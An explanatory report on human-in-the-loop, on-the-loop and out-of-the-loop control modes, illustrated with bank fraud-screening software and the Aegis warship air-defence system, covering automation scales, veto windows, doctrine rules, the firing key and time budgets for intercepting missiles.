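# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop control, with the Aegis combat system as the main example

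## The three control modes and the finer scales behind them

An automated decision system takes in information about a situation, selects a response and often carries it out. Banks use such systems to catch stolen cards, trading firms to buy and sell shares, and navies to shoot down missiles. Engineers, lawyers and military planners sort them by what a person can do about a response before it takes effect. A *human-in-the-loop* system carries out a response only after a person approves it. A *human-on-the-loop* system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A *human-out-of-the-loop* system acts without anyone being able to intervene before the response takes effect. A function's *control mode* is whichever of these arrangements applies at a given time. The Aegis combat system, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles, is a useful example because its crews can switch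 between modes.

A bank might use software that scores every card payment for signs of fraud, and an order for a £900 laptop on a customer's card might score high. With a human in the loop, the software recommends blocking the payment and waits for an analyst to approve the block. With a human on the loop, the software shows the analyst the payment and blocks it after sixty seconds unless the analyst cancels. With the human out of the loop, the software declines the payment while the buyer is still at the checkout, and the analyst sees it in a list the next morning or not at all.

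The software and the score can be identical in all three versions. The versions differ in what happens when the analyst does nothing. If the analyst is away, the in-the-loop bank blocks no payments, so a thief may get a laptop. The on-the-loop bank blocks every payment with a high score, including those from honest customers. The out-of-the-loop bank blocks the same payments whether or not the analyst is there.

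The words "of the given kind" matter because a system can use different control modes for different actions. While the analyst decides whether to block a payment, the payment either goes through or waits. If it waits, the software has placed a hold that nobody approved, so the bank has a human in the loop for blocking but out of the loop for holding. A customer whose card fails at a petrol station may see no difference between the two.

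### What the loop is

The loop is a cycle in which a system senses something, decides on a response, acts, and senses again to see what the action changed. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room, compares it with its setting, switches the boiler on or off, and reads the temperature again. An air-defence system runs the same cycle with radar, computers and missile launchers.

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, place the person at different points around this cycle. In their human-in-the-loop arrangement, the software recommends an action, and the command goes to the aircraft only after a person approves it. On the loop, the person receives status updates and gives guidance while the software acts independently. Out of the loop, the software may start with some guidance from an operator and then runs alone. Hobbs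 and Li also require, for the in-the-loop case, that events move slowly enough for the person to know the state of the system and evaluate the recommendation. The definition is clearer without that condition. A person who approves forty requests a minute without reading them can still refuse each one, so the mode is in-the-loop, even though the approvals are a weak safeguard.

In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing them, without expecting them to act. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that writers on AI shift between this information loop and a control loop, in which a signal travels back and changes what the machine does. The analyst with the morning list of blocked payments is in the information loop but not the control loop. Wilson and colleagues also argue that most decision systems contain no loop, because their data come from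 many sources and the outcome does not normally return to each one. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor, and some critics would drop the terms altogether. The definitions are still usable, though, because we can determine whether an analyst can stop a block even if the system contains no loop.

Machine-learning researchers use "human in the loop" in a different sense. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, applies it to workers who label the data a program learns from and to anyone who marks an email as spam. These people influence what a program will do later but do not approve or stop what it is doing now, so their work does not put the program in any particular control mode.

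### From undersea arms to weapons

The vocabulary grew out of engineering models of people operating machines. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the history of the field from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers began with the physical interface of displays and controls. From about 1955 they adapted systems engineering models to describe the whole closed loop, including the operator. In these models the operator is literally in the loop, as the component that turns a dial reading into a stick movement. After about 1970 researchers turned to computers that helped with the operator's decisions or carried them out.

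Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the operator's new job supervisory control. In the definition Rahwan quotes, one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop with whatever it controls.

Much of the early work concerned remote underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could control these vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of the job a computer might take over. SUPERMAN, an experimental system from the same laboratory, illustrates the definition. Its operator could record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the force on the arm exceeded a preset level, the nut was still on the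 thread, and the computer turned it again. Once the nut came away freely, the routine ended. The operator could interrupt at any point by pulling the control stick, or halt the arm with a stop button. In later terminology, this is human-on-the-loop control, because the computer ran the fast loop of turning, pulling and measuring by itself, while the operator watched and could intervene by hand in a slower outer loop.

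The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reported that fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs of this sort, with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

US Air Force planners adopted this wording, predicting that people would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quotes that prediction and sets out the full three-way division, which it presents as already common. It defines in-the-loop weapons as those that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons can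 do both "without any human input or interaction".

Taken literally, "human out of the loop" describes almost nothing, because somebody always decides where to switch a weapon on and what it may shoot at. Defining the mode by whether anyone can still intervene avoids this problem. Under that definition, a gun that fires with no one able to intervene, within limits an officer set an hour earlier, is out of the loop however carefully the officer chose them. The Pentagon has its own categories, and Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons both with and without a human supervisor.

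### The ten levels of 1978

Sheridan and Verplank had already drawn much finer distinctions in a report that set out a scale of ten levels of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the scale to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but according to the textbook, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to.

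The original table ran to three pages, and later writers shortened it. The familiar short form appears in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The three control modes fit onto the scale fairly well, though they are not part of it.

| Level | What the computer does | Control mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | In the loop (trivially, as nothing automated acts) |
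| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop, if the time is long enough to use |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
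| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The large step on the scale is from level 5 to level 6, the only step that changes what happens when a person does not respond. At level 5 the system does not act without a response, while at level 6 it goes ahead.

From level 7 upward, the person has no say over the single action, and the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, these levels describe information and have little to do with control. The differences still matter when an action repeats. If the bank's software reports every block immediately, an analyst who sees ten bad blocks in a row can switch it off before the eleventh. That analyst is out of the loop for each block but on the loop for the series, so it helps to say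 exactly which action a mode refers to.

At its lower end, the scale makes distinctions that the three modes do not. An analyst who sees every plausible response (block the payment, telephone the customer, ask for a password, let it pass) has more to decide than one who sees only the word "Block?" and two buttons, though both are in the loop.

The scale's own weakness is that it measures several things with one number. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the computer shows, levels 5 and 6 concern who triggers the action, and the higher levels concern reporting. The scale barely covers how data is gathered, so a warship with automatic radar and one that relies on a lookout with binoculars would both be at level 1 if an officer made every decision unaided.

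### Four functions with separate settings

Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, addressed this by dividing the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response, and acting. A designer rates each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. They presented the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

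Three defensive weapons that Human Rights Watch describes show how the settings can vary. The SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along the Demilitarized Zone in 2010, detects people with heat and motion sensors and sends a warning to a command centre. Soldiers there can speak to the person and decide whether to fire, so acquisition is automatic and most of the rest is human. Israel's Iron Dome automates more of the process. Its radar identifies an incoming rocket and its computer sends an operator a recommended response. Acquisition, analysis and much of the choice are therefore automatic, but the operator must still give the command to launch. In Germany's Mantis, which defends bases against incoming projectiles, engagement is automatic too, and the operator only has to monitor it.

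A single label for a whole system hides such differences, which can be serious. The analyst who approves every block at the bank sees only the payments that scored high, so frauds with a low score are never reviewed. The bank can truthfully say that a person makes every decision to block a payment, but software alone decides which payments that person reviews. The crew of an Aegis ship who approve each engagement (each use of a weapon against a target) are in a similar position, since computers assemble the picture on which they base their approval.

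People and machines can also swap roles, so that the machine supervises the person. Hobbs and Li discuss the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The pilot does the ordinary flying while software monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground. When a crash is imminent, the software takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. Its designers set it to act only after a human pilot would have manoeuvred, to avoid interfering with the mission. Asking for approval then would make no sense, because a pilot able to answer would already have pulled up.

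*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment which suggests that it matters to the people involved which function the computer takes. Participants worked on a changing control task, dividing the work with a computer in different ways. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. When the computer selected among the options, workload fell and participants understood the situation better, although performance improved only slightly. The results suggest that more sharing is not always better, but they come from a laboratory task and don't show how to arrange a ship's operations room.

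### What a system can do, may do and does

Disputes about control modes often persist because the parties are answering different questions. One is describing what the system can do, another what its users are allowed to let it do, and a third how they usually use it.

The SGR-1 illustrates the gap between capability and permission. Human Rights Watch reported that the sentry could not fire without a human command, but it also cited an engineering journal's report that the robot had an automatic mode, "in which it can make the decision". These statements can both be true, because the automatic mode is a capability and the required human command is a restriction on its use, which a government could lift without modifying the machine. Official assurances about weapons also mostly concern permission. The British Ministry of Defence said in 2011 that it "currently" did not intend to develop systems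 that operate without human intervention in the chain of command, and the US Department of Defense promised human control over lethal force "for the foreseeable future". Human Rights Watch welcomed these statements but noted that they did not rule out a change of policy as the technology improved.

Practice can differ from both. The C-RAM is a gun that the United States first deployed at bases in Iraq in 2005 to destroy incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A US Army publication says that a human operator certifies the target, which would make it a human-in-the-loop weapon. But Peter Singer, a specialist on robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, says that people make most of their decisions when they program the gun. During operation they have only half a second to veto its actions, and few are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment. By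 this account, the human is on the loop at most. This reluctance is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence.

Rahwan gives two reasons for having a person in the loop. The first is that a person can catch errors. For example, if a clerk's typing mistake makes an adult appear too young for credit, someone who sees the applicant's photograph may notice. The second is that a person can be held accountable, which gives them a reason to keep mistakes few. In practice, an operator can be blamed for an error they had no realistic chance of catching, and an organisation that mainly wants somebody to blame may be content with that.

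### The veto window

Whether supervision is real depends first of all on time. The *veto window* is the time between a person's first chance to see what the system will do and the last moment at which the person can stop it. If the planned action appears on the screen at time *t*₁ and a stop command has to arrive by *t*₂, the window is

W = *t*₂ − *t*₁.

The person needs time R to notice the message, understand it, decide and press the button. The veto can work only if W is greater than R.

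If W is shorter than human reaction time, the action takes effect before the operator can intervene, so the system acts exactly as it would with no operator present. This is out-of-the-loop control, even if the console has a stop button. Human Rights Watch similarly counts weapons as "fully autonomous" when they have a human on the loop but supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of it.

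Singer's half second is a harder case. Pressing a button when an expected light comes on takes a person roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second, so a veto within half a second is physically possible. But that leaves only about a quarter of a second for thinking. An operator might manage to act on a decision made beforehand, such as stopping the gun whenever a helicopter is taking off nearby, but could hardly read a display and weigh it against anything else. When the time limit is only a little longer than reaction time, a person can stop the machine but has little time to judge whether to do so. The time needed for that judgment depends on how much there is to understand.

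Both ends of the window take some care to locate. Mantis can fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. When it fires that fast, its operator has less than 4.5 seconds to react, because the computer needs some of that time before it can display anything. Human Rights Watch could not establish from its sources whether the operator's "monitoring" included a power to override, without which there is no window. When the window closes depends on which effect one has in mind. The guns of the Phalanx, the naval weapon from which the C-RAM derives, fire 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 50 to 75 a second. An operator who stops such a gun half a second after it opens fire was out of the loop for the 25 to 37 or so rounds already fired.

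A long window can also shrink in practice when one person has to handle several decisions at once. The bank's analyst has sixty seconds to cancel a block, which is plenty for one payment. But if a wave of fraud pushes the number of flagged payments to 200 a minute and only one analyst is on duty, the analyst has an average of 0.3 seconds for each, barely more than human reaction time. Each payment still has a sixty-second countdown, so the bank can truthfully tell its regulator that a person supervises every block, even though the analyst has no time to review most of them.

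## How the Aegis combat system divides work between crew and computer

Aegis joins a warship's radar, computers, displays and missile launchers into one defence against air attack. It dates from the Cold War, when Soviet warships and bombers could send many cruise missiles at an American aircraft carrier almost simultaneously. In *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a 2021 interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then head of the Aegis missile defence programme, recalled that the Navy knew its older weapons could not cope with such a raid. The first ship with Aegis, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983, according to the U.S. Navy fact file *AEGIS Weapon System*. By 2021 about 90 American cruisers and destroyers carried the system, and the Navy was running a version on land in Romania.

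Missiles have become harder to stop since then. Some now fly just above the sea faster than sound, hypersonic missiles manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere, and ballistic missiles arrive from space. Wayne Meyer, the officer who led Aegis's development, had already listed reaction time among his design principles in a 1973 briefing, and Druggan gives reaction time as a reason for automating some of the work. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, Aegis was the Navy's first system that could respond fully automatically to an intense air attack. Crews can also do much of the work by hand, or use one of several settings between manual and fully automatic.

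### One track, from radar echo to missile

Suppose a cruise missile comes over the horizon towards an Aegis destroyer. The ship's SPY-1 radar searches from the horizon to the zenith and can follow more than 100 objects at once. When it detects the missile, it starts a *track*, the system's record of one detected object, without anyone's approval. A program called Command and Decision then merges the radar's data with data from other sensors into a single file of tracks, as Watermolen (2025) describes in *The shield of the fleet*, an article for the Navy.

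The symbol on the screen is always slightly out of date. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 70 metres in a tenth of a second, so the computers have to estimate where it is now and where it will be when an interceptor reaches it. Druggan describes several other errors the system must allow for, including uncertainty about the ship's own position. Ships with recent Aegis software can also use data from a sensor elsewhere to fire at a missile below their own radar horizon, so the person who approves the shot cannot check the target on the ship's radar.

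The next step is identification. A sailor doing this by hand considers where the track is, how fast it is moving and what radio or radar signals it emits. The sailor also checks its response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly or civilian aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Context helps too, and Druggan points out that two aircraft flying close together, far from any airport, are probably not airliners. The sailor then labels the track as, for example, friend, unknown or hostile.

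A missing IFF reply is weak evidence that a contact is hostile, because the equipment at either end may be broken. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that instructs the crew to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that does not reply. If time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A human decision is therefore not necessarily more cautious than a computer's. A hurried sailor who follows this rule will treat a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder as hostile, just as a computer with the same rule would.

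Once a track looks hostile, the system has to rank it against other threats and match it with a weapon. In Watermolen's account, operators select the weapon, and the Weapon Control System calculates the timing, the interception point and the firing settings. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, the main Aegis contractor, described a more automated process in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*. He said the software can pair weapons with targets itself, weighing, for instance, whether to fire a long-range missile early or wait. The two accounts are compatible if the operator accepts or changes a pairing the computer has proposed.

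The ship's work continues after the missile leaves its launcher. Some missiles home in on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship points at the target during the last part of the flight. A destroyer has three radars for this job and a cruiser has four, so the weapon control software has to schedule the shots around them. Newer missiles such as the SM-6 carry their own radar, which reduces the problem. No sailor steers the missile, although the crew can destroy it in flight.

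### Doctrine statements

In most armed forces, "doctrine" means the official teaching on how to fight. On an Aegis ship, it also refers to *doctrine statements*, which are if-then rules that the crew enter to tell the system how to treat tracks that meet stated conditions. According to *Fire Control Systems*, operators use these statements to control the system's radar, Command and Decision, and weapons control programs. The conditions can include a track's location, speed, course and IFF reply. The resulting action can range from sending a radio query to launching a missile.

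The rules on real ships are not public, but an invented one might read:

> IF the track is within 20 nautical miles of the ship
> AND its speed is above 500 knots
> AND its course will bring it within 1 nautical mile of the ship
> AND it has not answered an IFF query
> THEN alert the crew and recommend an engagement.

An airliner passing overhead at 450 knots that answers the query fails two of the conditions, so the rule doesn't apply to it. A drone flying straight at the ship at 100 knots fails only the speed condition, but the rule doesn't apply to it either, so the crew would need a second rule or have to deal with the drone themselves. A friendly fighter returning at 550 knots with a broken transponder could meet all four conditions. With the rule as written, a sailor has a chance to recognise the fighter before anybody fires. If the last line said "THEN engage the track", the computer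 would attack the fighter unless somebody stopped it in time.

Changing that one line moves the engagement from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control, while the sensors, the conditions and the missile stay the same. A captain might want stricter conditions for the second version, because a false engagement may kill the fighter's crew, whereas a false alarm distracts the ship's crew for a few seconds.

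Kahn and colleagues describe three kinds of doctrine that help sort tracks without firing at anything. IFF doctrine automatically queries objects within a chosen area. Identification doctrine labels a track from its location, speed, course and IFF reply. Drop-track doctrine removes tracks from the display if they match the crew's criteria for false ones, such as echoes from bad weather. Druggan adds that crews have rules for how the system displays things.

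These functions shape what the crew see before they decide whether to launch a missile. If the criteria for dropping tracks are too broad, a real aircraft could disappear from the screen, leaving sailors no track to question. A wrong label is easier to catch because the track stays visible. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified sailors help identify a track for an engagement, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

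### The watch team and the firing key

The crew run air defence from the combat information center, a room of consoles inside the ship. An Aegis ship has about 300 sailors, but the watch that handles a fight has only ten or twelve people, according to Captain Galluch, a former commander of the Aegis destroyer USS Ramage. Paul Scharre interviews him in *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons. Druggan gives similar figures for the land site in Romania, where a rotation of about 33 people provides three watch sections of about eleven each.

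The captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf, can follow the overall situation on a large shared display while others work at individual consoles. The Navy has built some overlap into the watch stations so that one person's mistake or absence does not disable the team. The team's performance still depends on who is in it and what they are facing. Calfee and Rowe modelled the air-defence team of an Aegis cruiser in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* to study how skill, experience, fatigue, weather and the number of aircraft affect performance.

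Only the captain has the authority to activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate this authority to the tactical action officer in advance, but only in writing. When Galluch took command of the Ramage, he had eighteen years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships. Druggan says the captain is accountable for any weapon that leaves the ship, whatever the level of automation, and that a crew cannot blame the algorithm for a mishap.

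Even after activating a doctrine, the crew must turn a key in the fire inhibit switch (FIS) from red to green before a missile can launch. When the key is at red, the weapons have no voltage, so no software command can fire them. This safeguard works even if the doctrine statements are wrong. A badly written rule could select an airliner as a target, but the missile would stay in its launcher until someone turned the key.

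Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no active doctrine, as long as it was set up, tested and ready. He would activate it only if he expected a fight. Even then, he said, captains have to balance readiness to fire against the chance of firing by accident.

### Who fires in each mode

Galluch arranged a demonstration for Scharre at an Aegis simulation centre, with qualified sailors at the same consoles they would use at sea. For the first shot, the sailors worked manually, reporting each preparation step as they finished it. The tactical action officer then turned the key to green, Galluch gave the order, and a sailor pressed the button. The process took well under a minute.

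The team then switched to Semi-Auto mode, in which Command and Decision generated part of the firing solution, the calculations needed to hit the target. This cut the time by more than half. They took a third shot with Auto SM doctrine, named after the Navy's Standard Missile. According to Kahn and colleagues, Auto SM identifies threatening targets and notifies the crew, who must engage them manually.

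For the fourth shot they activated Auto-Special doctrine, under which the system fires by itself at targets that meet set conditions unless a person halts the engagement. The key was still at red when the simulated threat appeared. Galluch ordered it turned to green, and Scharre counted only a few heartbeats before a sailor announced that the missiles had launched. The tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red.

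In Auto-Special, the type of human control depends on when an officer turns the key from red to green. If the key stays at red until a threat appears, the first launch waits for an officer to turn it, which makes it human-in-the-loop control. But turning the key does not select a target. Once it is at green, the computer can also fire at a second track that meets the conditions a moment later, and for that track the officer is only on the loop. A crew that left the key at green for an hour would be on the loop, except when the computer acted too quickly for them to respond, which would put them out of the loop.

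In a final demonstration, the team let the computer fire and then pressed a button to abort the missile, which disappeared from the radar a few seconds later. If the effect that matters is the destruction of the target, the crew can therefore veto it until shortly before the missile arrives, instead of only until launch. The extra time may be useful against a distant aircraft, but a missile fired at something close to the ship is in the air only briefly.

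The following table sets out the main functions, with the control mode that applies to each single action.

| Function | What the computer does | What the crew can do | Control mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a track | Detects an object and follows it | Examine the track afterwards | Out of the loop |
| Sending an IFF query under IFF doctrine | Queries objects in a chosen area | Choose the area beforehand | Out of the loop |
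| Removing false tracks under drop-track doctrine | Takes matching tracks off the display | Set the criteria beforehand | Out of the loop |
| Identifying a track manually | Presents the evidence | Assign the identity | In the loop |
| Identifying a track under identification doctrine | Assigns an identity | Check it and do the work by hand | On the loop, if there is time to correct an error |
| Engaging manually, in Semi-Auto or with Auto SM | Prepares some or most of the shot | Decide whether to fire | In the loop |
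| Engaging with Auto-Special, key at green | Fires at tracks that meet the conditions | Halt the engagement or abort the missile | On the loop, if there is time to react |
| Switching to backup equipment after a failure | Detects the fault and reconfigures itself | Carry on with the fight | Out of the loop |

A single Aegis engagement can therefore combine all three modes, even when a sailor fires by hand.

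Calabrese expects crews to depend on this automation more and more. He told The War Zone that Aegis could in theory operate fully autonomously, and that its users choose how far it does so. He thinks some engagements happen so fast that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". He also said that the operator would be in the loop in the sense of knowing what is happening and being able to negate it, which this report calls human-on-the-loop control. Calabrese works for the company that sells the automation, but a Navy source supports his point about time. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a Navy training text about ships without Aegis, gives less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it. At the speed of the manual shot that Scharre watched, a crew could complete one shot in that time, perhaps two.

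Galluch likewise thought that manual control worked well against one or two threats. He worried that a small watch would start to miss things when cruise missiles arrived from several directions while it was controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and exchanging fire with patrol boats.

Calabrese called the operator's role "command by negation". Navies already use the term for an arrangement between people. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Mission Command Sea and Command Veto* defines it as authority delegated within set limits and exercised in the presence of the officer who delegated it. The subordinate acts, and the superior intervenes only to object. Auto-Special resembles this, with the computer in the subordinate's place. The comparison fails when something unexpected happens. A junior officer authorized to fire on fast, silent contacts may still hesitate on hearing over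 the radio that a friendly pilot has lost power. The computer checks only the conditions in its doctrine statement, so only the watch team can hesitate for other reasons.

### Where the public accounts differ

Sources name the modes differently. The CSIS interviewer listed manual, semi-auto, auto and auto-special, which matches the sequence Scharre watched. Kahn and colleagues describe doctrines instead, and their list for Aegis has no Semi-Auto. Peter Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) reportedly lists semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty modes, but not manual operation. The casualty mode has no counterpart in what Scharre, Druggan, or Kahn and colleagues describe. Better evidence is needed before treating Singer's list as a description of current ships.

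A more important disagreement concerns the mode just below Auto-Special. According to Kahn and colleagues, Auto SM alerts the crew and a person fires, which puts the person in the loop. Druggan said that in "auto" the system does the processing "all the way to pushing the button", and that in some cases it can push the button too, which would put the person on the loop. The accounts may differ because Kahn and colleagues' description, though published in 2024, relies on the 1991 manual and on research from 2003, and the Navy has updated the software many times since. Druggan was also speaking off the cuff. He added that crews can decide whether to have a person in the loop at the end or let the system proceed, so who fires may depend on how a ship has set up its rules.

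*Fire Control Systems* supports that reading. It presents doctrine statements as the way operators control the programs, and a mode may be little more than a name for the kind of statement that is active. If so, the whole ship need not be in one mode. It could have an Auto-Special rule for very fast missiles from one direction while its crew handled everything else by hand.

Much of the information needed to settle these questions is not public, including the actual thresholds, how often captains activate Auto-Special and how long an operator has to halt an engagement in that mode. The Navy let Scharre describe the demonstration but not record the exact commands the sailors used.

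### Aegis in combat

Ticonderoga took part in the Lebanon conflict in 1983, soon after entering service. Watermolen credits Aegis with supporting thousands of high-risk air intercepts there. This was a success for the system's radar picture and its command and control, but it is not evidence of how well the system chooses when to fire.

Since October 2023, Aegis ships have fought repeatedly in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. This has tested the system against broadly the kind of attack it was built for, although the attackers and many of their weapons are different. The number of drones and missiles shot down is a poor guide to the control mode, because it includes kills made under Auto-Special as well as shots the crew spent half a minute preparing by hand. An investigator trying to establish who decided to fire would need to know which doctrine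 statements were active, when the key was at green and whether a sailor pressed the button, and navies rarely publish such details. Galluch's remarks suggest manual control for a single slow drone and a stronger case for automation in a large raid, but that is an inference from one captain's views.

The same uncertainty applies to failures. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Knowing the type of weapon is not enough to determine whether a rule or a person had selected the target.

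### Why Aegis is an unusually favourable case

Delegating work to the computer is reasonable on an Aegis ship partly because of the targets. Very few harmless objects fly towards a warship just above the waves at twice the speed of sound, so a few measurements can identify such a missile with some confidence. Identification is harder for South Korea's sentry robot, because a soldier and a farmer walking towards a border fence may look the same to a heat sensor. Aegis loses much of this advantage with aircraft, since fighters and airliners can fly in the same airspace. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down. Moving the system ashore also raises new problems. In discussing the use of Aegis to defend Guam, Druggan asked whether a naval missile designed for interceptions over water would need more work before the Navy could use it over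 land.

A captain can also read through a doctrine statement line by line, think of an aircraft that would meet its conditions by mistake, and tighten those conditions. Scharre sees this as the main contrast with the US Army's Patriot missile system, where the automation reflects the intentions of designers and testers, which the operators may not fully understand, whereas the automation in Aegis is meant to capture the captain's intentions.

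The if-then rules depend on software that no captain can inspect in the same way. The condition "speed above 500 knots" is easy to understand, but the speed itself comes from radar processing, and an error there will carry through to the rule's result. Druggan said that engineers were already using machine learning to improve the algorithms that tell a ballistic missile's warhead from the objects around it. The information used by the rules can therefore become harder to explain even if the rules stay simple.

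*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American campaign group ARI, names Aegis among long-established weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Aegis captains have more freedom than that suggests, because they can rewrite doctrine statements at sea. But they have this freedom only because engineers built the system with adjustable rules and a physical key, neither of which a captain could add during a deployment, so on the whole Aegis supports ARI's argument.

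Long testing is another advantage. Watermolen describes testing that moves from desktop simulations to land-based sites, then to tests across several facilities, and finally to live trials at sea. The Navy tells crews about remaining defects so they can work around them. Druggan adds that equipment varies slightly from ship to ship, so engineers test the configuration each ship will receive. Testing has no natural end, because by 2021 the Navy was delivering two significant upgrades a year to ships with one of the newer versions of Aegis.

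Scharre wrote that nearly thirty years had passed since the Vincennes disaster without a similar incident, despite continuous deployments around the world. The Gettysburg has since shot down the fighter. More importantly, much of this impressive-looking record may reflect manual control, since a captain can sail for months with no active doctrine. If Galluch's habits are typical, most of those accident-free years are evidence about trained crews who fired nothing or approved each shot themselves. They provide much less evidence about Auto-Special. Assessing its safety would require a record of the hours it was active and the tracks it handled.

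The crews may be the hardest part of Aegis to copy. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's review of its Patriot accidents, told Scharre that the Navy had spent a lot of money on learning how to avoid another Vincennes. Aegis sailors also use their system every day among real ships and aircraft, so they find out when they have misread something. Patriot crews spend more of their time watching screens that show little activity, and Hawley thought their exercises were too easy to reveal how good the crews were. Commanders had little reason to make the exercises harder, because the Army judged commanders by how many trained crews they kept ready, and more demanding training could reduce that number.

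## Choosing a mode by the time available and the cost of error

A captain who approves every shot may fire too late, but letting the computer fire on its own may result in a friendly aircraft being shot down. To choose a mode, the captain can work out how many seconds a person would have to decide, estimate how much harm wrong shots and missed shots would do, compare the control modes on those figures, and decide in advance when to change mode. Each kind of target needs its own calculation, since a slow drone leaves far more time than a supersonic missile.

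Hobbs and Li offer a rough guide based mainly on time. They favour human-in-the-loop control when decisions are far apart, as in planning a trajectory, human-on-the-loop control when people may be too slow and need not approve every decision, and human-out-of-the-loop control when regular communication with an operator is impossible. The guide is a sensible starting point, but it does not specify how far apart decisions must be or how much an error matters.

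### The time budget

The *time budget* is the number of seconds left for human judgment after sensing, computing and acting have taken their share. For a missile flying just above the sea, the curve of the Earth determines when the clock starts, because a ship's radar cannot see the missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres is approximately

d = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height),

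with both heights in metres.

The numbers in this example are invented. The radar is 16 metres above the water and the missile flies at 4 metres, so the radar first detects it at 4.12 × (√16 + √4) = 24.7 km. The system takes 10 seconds to form a track. The crew want to hit the missile 8 km from the ship, and their interceptor takes 10 seconds to get there.

The missile therefore covers 16.7 km between the horizon and the meeting point. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, this takes 56 seconds. Subtracting 10 seconds for the track and 10 for the interceptor leaves about 36 seconds for judgment. At 900 metres a second, the missile covers the distance in less than 19 seconds, about one second short of the 20 needed for the track and the interceptor, so there is no time for judgment.

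The ship can still intercept the missile when the budget is negative. If the computer fires as soon as it has a track, the interceptor meets the faster missile about 7.4 km from the ship after roughly nine seconds of flight. A crew able to abort the interceptor could use some of that time to stop a mistaken shot. Supervision is therefore just possible, but requiring approval before firing would let the missile come closer.

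The time budget depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, the missile height and tracking time stay the same, and the interceptor averages 800 metres a second.

| Missile speed | Radar height | Meeting point | Time for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 16 m | 8 km | 36 s |
| 300 m/s | 16 m | 13 km | 13 s |
| 900 m/s | 16 m | 8 km | None |
| 900 m/s | 16 m | 3 km | 10 s |
| 900 m/s | 900 m, on an aircraft | 8 km | 118 s |

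A meeting point of 13 km is realistic. According to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, American destroyers had been intercepting Houthi missiles at eight miles (13 km) or more. Waiting until the missile is 3 km away gives the crew time to think but little chance of a second shot. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, reports that in January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's automated Phalanx gun destroyed it. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers a mile in just over five seconds.

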